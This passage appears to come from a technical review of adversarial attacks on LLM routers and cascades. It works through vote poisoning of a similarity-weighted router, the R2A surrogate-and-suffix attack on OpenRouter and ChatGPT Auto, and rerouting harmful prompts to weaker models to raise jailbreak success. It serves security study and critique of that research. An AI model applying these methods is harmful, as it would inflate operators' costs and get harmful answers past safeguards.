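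For attacks at query time, other experiments contradict this ranking. Shafran and colleagues upgraded 90 to 100 percent of queries on the similarity-weighted router, compared with 73 to 95 percent on the Llama router, but Zhang and colleagues later recorded 100 percent success against the Llama router on nearly all their benchmarks. The order evidently depends on the attack. The similarity-weighted router gets its embeddings from a closed OpenAI model, so an attacker can't compute gradients through it, but random search doesn't require gradients. Shafran and colleagues see no reason to expect routers that don't learn, such as rule-based ones, to resist attacks any better.

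Promptfoo's catalogue entry, *Life-Cycle Router Misrouting*, nevertheless uses the ranking to recommend similarity-weighted routers as a mitigation, while noting that independent reproduction of the study is not documented. Ten well-chosen tokens can fool such a router on at least nine queries in ten.

### Adding votes to a similarity-based router

The backdoor results are better evidence for the similarity-weighted router, but the lack of learned parameters is a doubtful explanation for them. With one strong and one weak class of model, and leaving out ties, the formula that Ong and colleagues give for this router's score reduces to a weighted share of the stored votes:

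*S(x) = (weight of the votes won by the strong model) / (weight of all votes)*

A planted vote therefore enters the score directly, without any training at all. Its effect is small because votes on unrelated queries count too. A false win for the strong model raises the scores of all queries, with or without the trigger, and an operator who recalibrates will raise the threshold to match. The attacker keeps only the extra weight that the planted votes get from resembling the triggered query. Three nonsense words in front of two different questions don't make those questions much more alike, which would explain the failure of the short trigger and the slight success of the long one. (If the threshold happened to lie well above the scores of the test questions, that would also have hidden small increases.)

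An attacker who knew how the router worked would plant votes on near copies of the text they meant to send later. Suppose the router stores 65,000 votes with an average weight of 30, and the strong model holds 22 percent of the total weight. Each planted vote weighs 100 for a matching query and 30 for any other. With these invented numbers, the scores are:

| Planted votes | Score of a matching query | Score of other queries |
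|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.221 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| 1,000 | 0.258 | 0.232 |
| 5,000 | 0.379 | 0.276 |

With 500 planted votes, matching queries score about 0.014 higher than the rest. That gap is larger than the spread of the thresholds that Zhang and colleagues calculated for this router on four kinds of question, which were all within 0.008 of one another. A few hundred well-aimed votes might therefore be enough to reroute many matching queries. Lin and colleagues did not test this version of the attack, and real similarities could make it easier or harder than the example suggests.

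Routers that look up fewer stored queries should be easier to poison. *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation for Efficient LLM Routing* (2025) describes one that looks up the single closest query in its training data, so one planted entry could determine where a particular question goes. The survey *Doing More with Less* (2025) describes another router, Eagle, which combines an overall ranking of models with a local ranking based on the nearest stored comparisons. An attacker could fill the local ranking with planted votes but would hardly change the overall one.

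Document retrieval is a rough precedent because it also selects only the closest few texts. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) reports that an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded 90 percent of the time with five planted texts in a database of millions. *TRIS* (2026) explains that an attacker without access to the search model can copy the expected question into the planted text. The similarity-weighted router is harder to poison than such a system because it averages over all its votes. Weighting close matches more heavily would remove some of that protection.

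### Getting false votes into the data

Lin and colleagues edited a copy of the training data rather than submitting votes to Chatbot Arena, where the attack would be harder. A visitor to the site writes the prompt and can easily include a trigger, but can't choose which two models answer it. Ong and colleagues sorted the models into ten tiers and used the top two as the strong class and the third as the weak class. A false vote helps the backdoor only if the site happens to pair a strong model with a weak one and the visitor votes for the strong one without seeing the names.

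In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker can accurately identify which model wrote an answer, even when its name is hidden, and use this to vote for or against a chosen model. They told Chatbot Arena in August 2024 and helped its team develop defenses. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) lists authentication, rate limits and the detection of malicious votes among the proposed defenses.

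*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows, using a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, that a few hundred new votes can raise a model's rank. Models with nearly equal ratings can swap places after a tiny change. The result doesn't show that a few hundred votes could plant a backdoor in a router, because a trigger has to appear in the training data often enough for the router to learn to respond to it.

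Two studies of language models, neither involving a router, reached different conclusions about what determines that number. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) concludes that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned samples however large the training set is. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a forum post about a different attack, reports that the percentage matters instead, since 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

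Whether an attack depends on the share or the number of corrupted votes matters for Max, a router that Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) built from more than 5 million votes, according to Arena's *Introducing Max*. Ten percent of that would be 500,000 votes, which would be very hard to submit unnoticed. If the number matters instead, the about 10,000 entries in the Lin experiment would make up only 0.2 percent. Max became the default option in Arena's direct chat in May 2026, and Arena updates it periodically, so later votes could reach a future version. Max sends each prompt to the model it rates most capable, so a company that wanted more traffic for its own model would have a motive to manipulate the votes.

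Training data can also misdirect queries when nobody has tampered with it. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Kassem and colleagues, examined 48 harmful queries that a router had sent to the weak model and found that 45 closely resembled samples in the training data. The researchers call this a potential backdoor. An attacker could try to produce the same effect on purpose, though the finding is not evidence that anyone planted those samples.

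An attacker can also target a router that keeps learning from its own traffic, because ordinary queries can become training data without any vote. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that someone who sends many queries and sees which model answers could bias later rounds of training. None of the systems it reviews addresses this risk, as all of them are described as being trained once on a fixed dataset.

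## Attacking a router when only its choices are visible

The Route to Rome Attack (R2A) needs only a list of the models the target router can choose from and the router's choice for each query. Tang and colleagues posted it in April 2026 and presented it at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics that July.

The attacker sends 120 ordinary queries to the target router and trains a surrogate router to imitate its choices. The attacker then searches for a suffix of at most 30 tokens that makes the surrogate pick an expensive model, and appends that same suffix to every query. On OpenRouter, the 120 queries cost $0.98.

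### Training the surrogate

Instead of relying on a single surrogate, R2A combines several routers and uses the target's choices to decide how much weight each one gets. Five of them are open-source:

- RouteLLM's BERT router and its fine-tuned Llama router
- P2L, short for Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which predicts a separate ranking of models for each prompt
- GraphRouter, which treats queries and models as points in a network
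- RouterDC, which learns embeddings that place a query close to the models that answer it well

When one of these routers was the target, the researchers left it out of the surrogate. The routers choose among different sets of models, so a learned matrix converts their outputs into scores for the target's models.

The last member is a small router that the attacker trains from scratch. It multiplies a query's 384-number embedding by a 384 × 16 matrix and then by a 16 × m matrix, where m is the number of models the target can choose from. The surrogate's prediction is

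*softmax(α₀z₀ + α₁z₁ + … + α₅z₅)*

Here z₀ holds the small router's scores for the target's models, and z₁ to z₅ hold the converted scores of the open-source routers. The weights α are never negative and add up to 1, and the softmax function turns the total scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights and matrices to match the 120 recorded choices. If the target works like one of the open-source routers, training can give that router most of the weight. Otherwise, the small router can learn some of what the others miss.

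The small router could use a single 384 × m matrix, where m is the number of models, but Tang and colleagues split it in two to reduce the number of values they had to learn from so few examples. With 58 models, the number that OpenRouter's *January Release Spotlight* gives for its router, the split cuts the values from 22,272 to 7,072, but with two models it raises them from 768 to 6,176. It reduces the number of values only when there are at least 17 models. Among the targets in the experiments, only P2L and OpenRouter had that many.

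The team also tried budgets of 50 to 150 queries. Against the BERT router, increasing the budget from 80 to 120 queries raised the share of attacked queries that reached the strong model from 58 to 87 percent. For most targets, increasing it beyond 120 made little difference.

### Optimizing the suffix

Once the surrogate is ready, the attacker can do the rest of the work without contacting the target. The search adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 method for finding suffixes that jailbreak language models. It starts with exclamation marks and repeats these steps:

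1. Use gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would most increase the probability of a strong model, and list the best 256 for each position.
2. Make 64 copies of the suffix, and in each copy replace the token at one random position with a random token from that position's list.
3. Run the copies through the surrogate and keep the best one.

The search begins with one query and adds another whenever the suffix works on all the queries so far, up to 420. Each round takes about 31.5 seconds on one Nvidia RTX A6000 processor. The search can run for up to 3,000 rounds, or about 26 hours, but it usually stops much earlier.

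The surrogate's members are built on different language models, so their gradients can differ enormously in size. If the attacker simply added them up, the router with the largest gradients would decide nearly everything. Tang and colleagues therefore rescale each router's values so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The following invented example has two routers with equal weight:

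| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router 1, raw | 200 | 500 | 300 |
| Router 2, raw | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Sum of raw values | 200.02 | 500.01 | 300.05 |
| Router 1, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Router 2, rescaled | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of rescaled values | 0.25 | 1 | 1.33 |

Token B has the highest raw sum, even though Router 2 ranks it last. After rescaling, token C has the highest sum because it does fairly well on one router and best on the other. Rescaling also loses information, since a router's lowest value becomes 0 even if that token would have done serious harm. The effect of this loss is limited because the gradients only determine which candidates to try, and the surrogate still scores each candidate before the search keeps one.

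### Strong-model rates before and after

The researchers tested the suffixes on new questions of the three kinds used to build the suffixes: multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and conversational requests. They also tested them on three sets not used in building them: SimpleQA (short factual questions), Arena-Hard (difficult requests from real users) and RouterArena (a mixture designed for testing routers). They divided each target's models into strong and weak groups by public rankings, size and price.

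The table gives the average percentage of queries that went to the strong group, except in the last column, which is calculated from the others. The gadget is the one from Shafran and colleagues, made on the similarity-weighted router.

| Target | Unmodified | Gadget | "Let's think step by step" | R2A | Implied upgrade rate for R2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, BERT | 40 | 77 | 52 | 89 | 82 |
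| RouteLLM, matrix factorization | 56 | 88 | 54 | 95 | 89 |
| GraphRouter | 64 | 63 | 65 | 87 | 64 |
| RouterDC | 72 | 87 | 79 | 94 | 79 |
| P2L | 67 | 59 | 74 | 74 | 21 |
| OpenRouter | 27 | 44 | 42 | 74 | 64 |

Tang and colleagues call these percentages attack success rates, but they include queries that would have gone to a strong model anyway. (An appendix says the measure counts only queries that switch from weak to strong, which can't be right, because unmodified queries would then score zero.) If a share c of queries goes to the strong group without the suffix and a share a with it, the upgrade rate is about

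*(a − c) / (1 − c)*

For OpenRouter, this is 0.47 / 0.73, or 64 percent. For P2L, it is 0.07 / 0.33, or 21 percent. The suffix therefore moved only about one in five of the queries it needed to move on P2L, despite an apparent success rate of 74 percent. The formula assumes the suffix never moved a query from strong to weak. If it sometimes did, the true upgrade rates are higher.

The starting rates depend heavily on the type of question. GraphRouter sent every mathematics problem to the strong group before the attack, so the suffix could not raise that rate. This fits *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, which describes three open routers and two commercial ones whose choices are driven by the question's category.

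"Strong" also means different things for different routers. Mixtral 8x7B is the weak model for the RouteLLM routers but belongs to GraphRouter's strong group. RouterDC's strong group has two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and its weak group has models of the same size. The suffix can therefore change RouterDC's choices but probably has little effect on cost. It may also make some answers worse. RouterDC normally sent 94 percent of mathematics problems to its weak group, which includes a model specialized in mathematics, and the suffix moved more than half of those problems to the strong group.

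### Triggers that did not transfer

The gadget worked well on the matrix factorization and BERT routers, which were trained on the same data as the router it came from. It had no real effect on GraphRouter and reduced P2L's strong-model rate from 67 to 59 percent. On multiple-choice questions, P2L's rate fell from 74 to 52 percent. The transfer rates in the original paper were therefore high partly because all four open-source routers came from one family.

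The gadget also worked on RouterDC, which is outside that family, but almost any added text easily influenced that router. The readable trigger that Lin and colleagues obtained from GPT-4o raised RouterDC's rate to 91 percent, close to the 94 percent R2A reached. Zhang and colleagues also found that the results of their attack without router access varied by router. An attacker who can't see the target's choices can't tell whether a trigger is helping, doing nothing or sending queries to the weaker model.

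R2A had a clear advantage on GraphRouter, where no other method raised the rate by more than 5 percentage points. On some other routers, simple text did about as well. "Let's think step by step" matched R2A on P2L, and the GPT-4o trigger reached 80 percent on the fine-tuned Llama router, compared with 81 for R2A and 62 for unmodified queries. On the similarity-weighted router, R2A raised the rate from 24 to 77 percent, and the GPT-4o trigger raised it to 64. Tang and colleagues write that R2A substantially outperforms earlier attacks, but this is true for only some of these routers.

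The comparison also favors R2A because only R2A queried the target. With the same number of queries, an attacker could make 40 gadgets, try each on three queries and keep the best. Tang and colleagues tested neither this approach nor a suffix of random tokens.

### OpenRouter in 2026

On OpenRouter, the suffix raised the strong-model rate from 12 to 89 percent on multiple-choice questions and from 25 to 93 percent on RouterArena. It had much less effect on the other two unfamiliar sets. The rate rose from 0 to 31 percent on SimpleQA and from 57 to 61 percent on Arena-Hard, where the change was well within the standard deviation of 15 points across three runs.

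The rates for unmodified queries are also unreliable. On mathematics, they averaged 37 percent with a standard deviation of 53 points. With three runs, this is possible only if one sent nearly every problem to a strong model and the other two sent very few. Conversational requests were similar, with an average of 32 percent and a standard deviation of 46 points. Perhaps the service changed between runs. With the suffix added, the rates were stable at 88 percent for mathematics and 79 percent for conversation, so the suffix clearly had an effect, but the size of that effect depends on which baseline was normal.

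This was probably not the router that Shafran and colleagues had attacked. OpenRouter began testing NotDiamond's technology in January 2025, according to its *Happy New Year! Introducing a new Auto Router* (2025), and an older version of its documentation page *Auto Router* names NotDiamond as the company behind the router's choices. That version also lists GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were in the strong group in the R2A experiments. If the target was NotDiamond's router, a service that had barely responded to gadgets in 2024 was vulnerable to a suffix fitted to its own choices.

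The average price per million tokens rose by a factor of 2.7 on multiple-choice questions and 2.9 on RouterArena. On RouterArena, the average answer also grew from 356 to 740 tokens, so the cost per answer rose roughly sixfold. The added length alone doubled the cost per answer, although Tang and colleagues call the overhead from changes in length negligible. On SimpleQA, answers shrank from 1,034 to 513 tokens, which would have offset some of the higher price.

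OpenRouter charges customers the normal price of whichever model it picks, so an attacker who uses the suffix on their own account pays for the upgrade. The likely victim is an application that pays OpenRouter and lets its users write the queries. A user of that application might not see which model answered, but could collect 120 choices through a separate OpenRouter account. The suffix might then work less well in the application, which can restrict the list of models and add its own instructions around the user's text. The experiments did not test this.

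OpenRouter has since replaced this router. OpenRouter's *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market* announced a version that takes into account which models customers spend money on. According to OpenRouter's current *Auto Router* page, a fast model now rates eleven aspects of each request, and the router combines the ratings with live prices, benchmark results and signals from earlier in the conversation. A suffix made for the old router may well fail on the new one. But customers can now also request the list of candidate models, their estimated costs and the reason for the choice. That is much more information than R2A had, and a new attack could use it to train a better surrogate.

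### Which parts of the method matter

Tang and colleagues repeated the attack without the small trainable router, and then without rescaling the gradients. The table below gives strong-model rates in percent. The "no attack" column averages their results for unmodified queries across the three kinds of question used to build the suffixes.

| Target | No attack | Full R2A | No small router | No rescaling |
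|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterDC | 63 | 83 | 30 | 33 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 60 | 83 | 75 | 78 |
| Matrix factorization | 50 | 95 | 70 | 49 |
| Similarity-weighted | 26 | 81 | 61 | 63 |

Both parts helped on all four targets. Without rescaling, the attack had no effect on the matrix factorization router. The RouterDC results are strange, because both reduced versions did far worse than no attack. Either the weaker suffixes pushed queries toward the weak group or the two sets of figures are not comparable. The rates for the full attack also differ from the main results by up to 8 points, so small differences in this table mean little.

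The paper credits the small router's success to its efficient design, but all four of these targets choose among seven models or fewer, so splitting the matrix saved nothing. The benefit more likely comes from having a component, of any design, that can learn from scratch how the target routes queries.

The team tested one defense, which inserts spaces into the suffix to break up its tokens. It barely helped the BERT router, where the strong-model rate on Arena-Hard fell from 84 to 81 percent. RouterDC stayed at 100 percent, but that result is uninformative because it sent at least 97 percent of the same queries to the strong group even without a suffix. On GraphRouter, the spaces lowered the Arena-Hard rate from 83 to 73 percent. The rate for unmodified queries was 67 percent, so the defense removed 10 of the 16 points the attack had added. On conversational requests, it removed only 2 of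 27 points. A real operator would also have to insert spaces throughout the query, because they wouldn't know where the suffix began.

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* instead recommends that the router rely on information the application controls, such as the type of task or the customer's account tier. A suffix can't change this information. But a general chatbot often has little information about a request apart from the user's text, and would lose much of the benefit of routing if it ignored that text.

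### The test on GPT-5 Auto

ChatGPT's Auto mode chooses between Instant, which answers quickly, and Thinking, which reasons for longer before answering. ChatGPT didn't show which one it had chosen, so Tang and colleagues used a suffix made for OpenRouter. They took 50 questions from the unfamiliar sets and asked each one with and without the suffix, in temporary chats so that earlier conversations couldn't affect the answers.

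They then estimated the router's choices from the style of the answers, using a logistic regression trained on the words and short phrases that distinguish Thinking answers from Instant ones. Known Thinking answers scored 0.87 on average, and known Instant answers scored 0.23. Answers in Auto mode averaged 0.41 without the suffix and 0.69 with it. If style depended only on whether Thinking or Instant wrote the answer, these averages would mean that Thinking's share had risen from 28 to 72 percent.

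The researchers also had a language model compare the two answers to each question. It preferred the answer with the suffix on 32 questions (64 percent) and the other answer on 18. If the suffix made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6 or 7 percent of the time. The model judged the answers on comprehensiveness, diversity and how well they empowered the reader, and was not asked which was correct.

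Both measurements depend on the text of the answer, which the suffix could have changed without affecting the router. The paper's example of a suffix made for OpenRouter reads:

*decipherthispoem.alphabetical}Yi-encodedoutput*

Unlike most of the other suffixes, this one contains recognizable English. A model might treat it as an instruction and write a longer or more elaborate answer. The style classifier was trained on ordinary answers, so it could misclassify an Instant answer to an unusual request as a Thinking answer.

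Tang and colleagues tried to rule this out by adding suffixes to 30 math problems and sending them all to GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 81.6 to 87.8 percent with a suffix from the matrix factorization router and stayed at 89.7 percent with one from the BERT router. They conclude that a change of model improved the GPT-5 answers. The test can't support that conclusion, because it used different suffixes on a different model and measured correctness instead of style. It was also too small, since GPT-4's two scores without any suffix differ by 8 points. In addition, none of the percentages corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 30.

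The researchers don't report asking the same questions with and without the suffix while ChatGPT was set to Instant, a simple test that would have separated the two explanations. If the style score had risen there too, the suffix itself would have been responsible.

The paper's most direct evidence is a single example, a question about the pressure of carbon dioxide. ChatGPT answered it immediately and incorrectly without the suffix, but with the suffix it showed 51 seconds of reasoning and answered correctly. The paper doesn't report how many of the 50 questions led to visible reasoning, which would have been more convincing than the style scores.

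Even visible reasoning doesn't prove that the router changed its choice. The OpenRouter experiments included GPT-5.1, so the ChatGPT test probably took place after that model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, as quoted by Willison, describes Instant as able to trigger its own reasoning before answering, while Auto continues to route queries. If the test used GPT-5.1, the suffix might have made Instant reason for longer without sending anything to the Thinking model. That would still use more of OpenAI's computing time, but it would be an attack on the model, not the router. ChatGPT has changed again since then, and OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the current default for free users.

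### Suffixes against cascades

In May 2026, a month after the R2A preprint, *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) applied suffixes to cascades. Its black-box attacker can send queries and observe the final answers, response times and costs. The times and costs may reveal how far along the cascade a query went, since every extra model adds to both.

Sun and colleagues attack cascades that follow FrugalGPT, where the component that decides whether to continue to a stronger model reads both the query and the cheap model's answer. A suffix aimed only at that component may fail because the cheap model still answers confidently and well, while one that only makes the cheap model answer wrongly may fail because a stronger model corrects the mistake. They therefore alternate between adding tokens that make the cheap model's answer wrong and tokens that make the cascade more likely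 to continue. When choosing the second kind, they prefer tokens that leave the wrong answer unchanged. If there are none, they accept a different wrong answer, and they ignore the answer only if that fails too.

An attacker who wants both high costs and wrong answers faces a tradeoff, because each extra model costs money but may also get the answer right. Sun and colleagues control this tradeoff with a setting p between 0 and 1. When a query already has a wrong answer, the attack pushes it to the next model with probability p and otherwise tries to get the cascade to stop. Raising p increases the cost but preserves fewer of the errors.

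In tests on 33 combinations of models and decision components, the attack raised token costs by up to 148.9 percent and running time by up to 108.9 percent, and reduced accuracy by up to 84.6 percent. These are the largest effects in experiments that include white-box attacks, so an outsider who sees only answers, times and costs should expect smaller effects.

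## Pushing queries to the weaker model: a controlled comparison

Nearly all the attacks described so far raise a router's score so that it picks an expensive model. An attacker who wants worse or harmful answers usually has to lower the score. In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues used the same attacks on the same four routers to both raise and lower scores, before building a filter to detect such inputs. They found that lowering a score is usually harder than raising it. The exception was the matrix factorization router, where harmful prompts succeeded almost as often as against the weak model alone.

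### Three attacks and three aims

The researchers attacked the RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. They assumed an attacker who wanted a higher bill, worse answers or harmful answers, so they ran each attack in both directions, pushing queries toward the strong model and toward the weak one. Each attack produced ten universal triggers, which they placed before the queries.

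The gray-box attack is the random token search of Shafran and colleagues. The white-box attack is the gradient search of Lin and colleagues, which could be run only on the fine-tuned Llama router. The "box-free" attack uses readable triggers written by GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues used the four target routers to choose the queries that GPT-4o imitated, so an attacker with no access to any router, as the name suggests, might do worse.

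They set each threshold at the median score for each kind of question, so half the queries went to each model before the attack. The table shows the percentage of queries that each attack moved to its intended model, counting only those that originally went to the other model.

| Router | Attack | Up, mathematics | Down, mathematics | Down, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gray-box | 98.6 | 74.2 | 23.4 |
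| BERT | Readable trigger | 90.4 | 38.8 | 13.5 |
| Matrix factorization | Gray-box | 99.2 | 94.8 | 92.4 |
| Matrix factorization | Readable trigger | 62.8 | 77.4 | 62.6 |
| Similarity-weighted | Gray-box | 89.6 | 71.4 | 44.8 |
| Similarity-weighted | Readable trigger | 79.4 | 17.8 | 10.2 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | Gray-box | 85.8 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | Readable trigger | 41.0 | 29.8 | 35.8 |
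| Fine-tuned Llama | White-box | 69.2 | 8.6 | 5.5 |

On mathematics questions, the gray-box attack moved an average of 93 percent of queries to the stronger model when aimed upward and 63 percent to the weaker model when aimed downward. Readable triggers averaged 68 percent upward and 41 percent downward. Downward attacks worked best on mathematics, but across all three kinds of question, most of their success rates were below 60 percent.

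The attack lowers accuracy more when the two models are further apart in accuracy. On the matrix factorization router, the gray-box attack cut the share of correct mathematics answers from 38 to 15.1 percent, close to the 14 percent that Mixtral gets by itself. On multiple-choice questions, the models are only 13 points apart, so sending every query to Mixtral instead of splitting them evenly would lower accuracy by about 6.5 points.

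### Why lowering a score is harder

Zhang and colleagues argue that adding any trigger text makes a query look more complex, particularly if the text contains rare words or gibberish. This helps an attacker who wants the query to look hard but hinders one who wants it to look easy.

The Llama router is the clearest case. The gray-box attack was meant to lower its scores but sent more queries to the strong model instead. The share going to Mixtral, the weaker model, fell from 50 to 32.5 percent for multiple-choice questions and to 42.9 percent for open-ended requests. On mathematics, readable triggers moved nearly three times as many queries to the weaker model on this router as gibberish did, and they lowered the average score on all four routers.

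The researchers also examined the Llama router's internal representations. They took 1,129 open-ended questions that had scored below the threshold and 1,156 that had scored above it, and added triggers designed to raise the score. In a two-dimensional plot of these representations, the questions with triggers formed a compact cluster, well away from the ordinary simple questions and closer to the complex ones. That supports the explanation, but the plot covers only one router.

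The BERT router's results count against a simpler explanation, that scores have more room to rise than to fall because most of the thresholds are below 0.35. This router's threshold for mathematics was 0.55, so its scores had slightly more room to fall, yet the gray-box attack raised the average score by 0.28 and lowered it by only 0.10.

The search method could also matter, because the gray-box attack scores the trigger without a question, and a phrase that looks easy by itself doesn't make the question after it any easier. But the white-box attack, which optimizes the trigger together with sample questions, did no better on the Llama router.

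Other experiments had similar results. The gadgets that Shafran and colleagues transferred between routers rarely moved a query from the strong model to the weak one. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem and colleagues added mathematical or programming keywords to writing, science and role-play queries that had gone to the weak model, and an average of 98 percent switched to the strong one. An attacker can easily add signs of difficulty to a question but has to rewrite it to remove the ones already there.

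### The matrix factorization router

On the matrix factorization router, every downward attack moved more than 54 percent of queries to the weaker model on all three kinds of question. Readable triggers worked better downward than upward on mathematics. The same router was among the harder ones to push upward, with upward rates below 70 percent on multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues note the contrast but don't explain it.

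The earlier tests with random tokens suggest a possible reason. On multiple-choice questions, random tokens upgraded the most queries on the Llama router, followed by the similarity-weighted, BERT and matrix factorization routers. The order was reversed for the gray-box attack's success rate at pushing mathematics queries to the weaker model. If a router scores odd text as hard, adding odd text is less likely to lower a query's score. Odd text barely changes the matrix factorization router's score, but ordinary English seems to lower it, as the plain instructions did on mathematics problems.

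Four routers are too few to establish a rule, and the order changes for harmful prompts, where the similarity-weighted router was easier to push down than the BERT router. Still, Zhang and colleagues' explanation is too general. It fits routers that treat unfamiliar text as a sign of difficulty, but not all routers do. In the R2A experiments, a gadget meant to push queries up had the opposite effect on the P2L router.

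(The size of the change in the matrix factorization router's scores is unclear. The paper gives an average rise of 0.87 for the upward attack on mathematics and an average fall of 0.37 for the downward one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first requires an original average below 0.14 and the second an average above 0.37. The number of queries moved is more reliable, because it agrees with the drop in correct answers.)

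### Transfer between routers

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer with six sets of triggers designed to raise the score. Four came from the gray-box attack, one for each router, and the other two came from the white-box and box-free attacks. They tried each set on all four routers with all three kinds of question, for a total of twelve combinations. Most sets had a success rate above 60 percent in more than half of the combinations. However, three of the twelve combinations for each gray-box or white-box set involve the router it was made for, so the results make the triggers seem to transfer better than they do.

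They then compared gray-box triggers across routers on mathematics problems. The BERT router was the easiest target, as triggers from every other router moved more than 86 percent of its weak-model queries. Triggers from the matrix factorization and similarity-weighted routers worked well on every router except the Llama one.

Shafran and colleagues found nearly the reverse on multiple-choice questions, where transferred gadgets worked best on the Llama router and much less well on the BERT router. Both teams used the same search and routers, but different questions. An operator can't use either result to pick a router that resists triggers made elsewhere.

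The paper reports no test of whether triggers that lower one router's score transfer to other routers. Someone who wants harmful answers from a router they can't inspect would need them to. The results on known routers suggest that transfer would be unreliable, because a string that lowers one router's score may raise another's.

### The test on harmful prompts

To measure the effect on safety, the team used 50 harmful questions in five forms each, 250 prompts in total. One form was the plain question. The other four used known jailbreak techniques: a long template, an unreadable suffix, a story nested inside other stories, and a short readable rewrite. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful.

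On the matrix factorization router, the gray-box attack moved 92.4 percent of the prompts that had been going to GPT-4o to Mixtral, and the jailbreak success rate rose from 42.8 to 73.4 percent. The same attack did not work on the Llama router. It moved about 4 percent of all prompts from GPT-4o to Mixtral but about 7 percent in the other direction, and the success rate fell from 40.4 to 39.5 percent. Readable triggers raised the success rate on that router to 50.8 percent.

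Zhang and colleagues report that plain questions and short rewrites were the easiest to reroute, while the trigger hardly changed where the BERT and similarity-weighted routers sent the nested stories. They suggest that long templates and unreadable suffixes interfere with the trigger. Their breakdown by prompt type is hard to interpret because the values labeled as success rates seem to match Mixtral's overall share of prompts. Short prompts may have gone to Mixtral more often even without the trigger.

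### What the safety gap allows

The attack changes which model answers, so its effect can be estimated from how often each model gives a harmful answer. Mixtral did so for 76 percent of the prompts and GPT-4o for 10.4 percent. If w is the share of prompts that go to Mixtral, then

*jailbreak success rate ≈ 76w + 10.4(1 − w)*

With an even split, this gives 38 + 5.2 = 43.2 percent. The formula assumes that the router doesn't favor either model with the prompts most likely to succeed. The predictions come close to the measured rates:

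| Router and attack | Mixtral's share | Predicted success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, none | 50.0 | 43.2 | 42.8 |
| Matrix factorization, gray-box | 96.2 | 73.5 | 73.4 |
| Matrix factorization, readable trigger | 81.3 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Similarity-weighted, gray-box | 72.6 | 58.0 | 58.9 |
| BERT, gray-box | 61.4 | 50.7 | 52.4 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, gray-box | 47.8 | 41.8 | 39.5 |
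| Fine-tuned Llama, readable trigger | 67.0 | 54.4 | 50.8 |

The close fit on the matrix factorization router suggests that the triggers did not noticeably change how likely either model was to answer. Nearly all the extra harm came from the change of model.

The gain from an attack is therefore about

*(rise in the weak model's share) × (difference between the two models' success rates)*

For the matrix factorization router, the calculated gain is 0.462 × 65.6, or 30.3 percentage points, and the measured gain was 30.6. An attack starting from an even split between the models could have gained at most 32.8 points. If Mixtral had given harmful answers to 20 percent of the prompts instead of 76 percent, the same rerouting would have gained 4.4 points. An operator can therefore limit the damage by choosing a weak model with better safeguards, even if the router remains just as easy to manipulate.

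Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) reach the same conclusion for cascades in *False Floors*. They write that an adversary who can force requests onto the cheap model "gets whatever that model costs" in harm. They assume an adversary can do this, citing the RerouteGuard study as motivation, and do not carry out such an attack.

The cheaper model can be the safer one. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked twelve open models by the usefulness of their answers and by their security, which includes refusing harmful requests and resisting malicious instructions. Foundation-Sec-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, ranked first for security and ninth for usefulness. The much larger Qwen3.5-27B ranked fourth for usefulness and ninth for security. In a system that paired these two, rerouting harmful prompts to Foundation-Sec-8B would probably lower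 the attacker's success rate, so the greater danger would be rerouting them to Qwen3.5-27B.

Choosing the safest model can mean more refusals of harmless requests. In a pool of 44 models that Bhatti and Vaddina examined, the one that produced the least harm refused such requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

An attacker may gain little in this particular test, because Mixtral is an open model that anyone can download and query without the router. Rerouting matters more when the weak model isn't publicly available, or when the application gives its models access to private data or tools. Zhang and colleagues mention that an attacker might use a compromised weak model to attack others, but they didn't test this.

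### Harmful prompts that reach the weak model anyway

Routers can send harmful prompts to the weaker model without any attack. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem and colleagues ran 50 plainly harmful requests through three of the RouteLLM routers. The matrix factorization router sent only 4 percent of them to the strong model and the BERT router 8 percent. The Llama router sent 48 percent, about the same as a coin toss. (A chart in the same paper gives 2 percent for the matrix factorization router, a difference of one prompt.)

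Routers that estimate difficulty probably send these requests to the weaker model because most are short and simply worded. When Kassem and colleagues added unreadable suffixes from a known jailbreak technique, the matrix factorization router sent 16 percent of the requests to the strong model. The suffixes were meant to overcome a model's refusal, but they also seem to have raised the router's difficulty estimates.

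The weak model in this test was Mistral-7B, which complied with every request in every form. GPT-4o refused all the plain requests and all those with unreadable suffixes, but complied with 60 percent of those rewritten with persuasion techniques. With 96 percent of the plain requests going to Mistral, the overall success rate would be about 96 percent, compared with zero if GPT-4o had answered them all. Adding a trigger could raise the rate by at most another 4 points.

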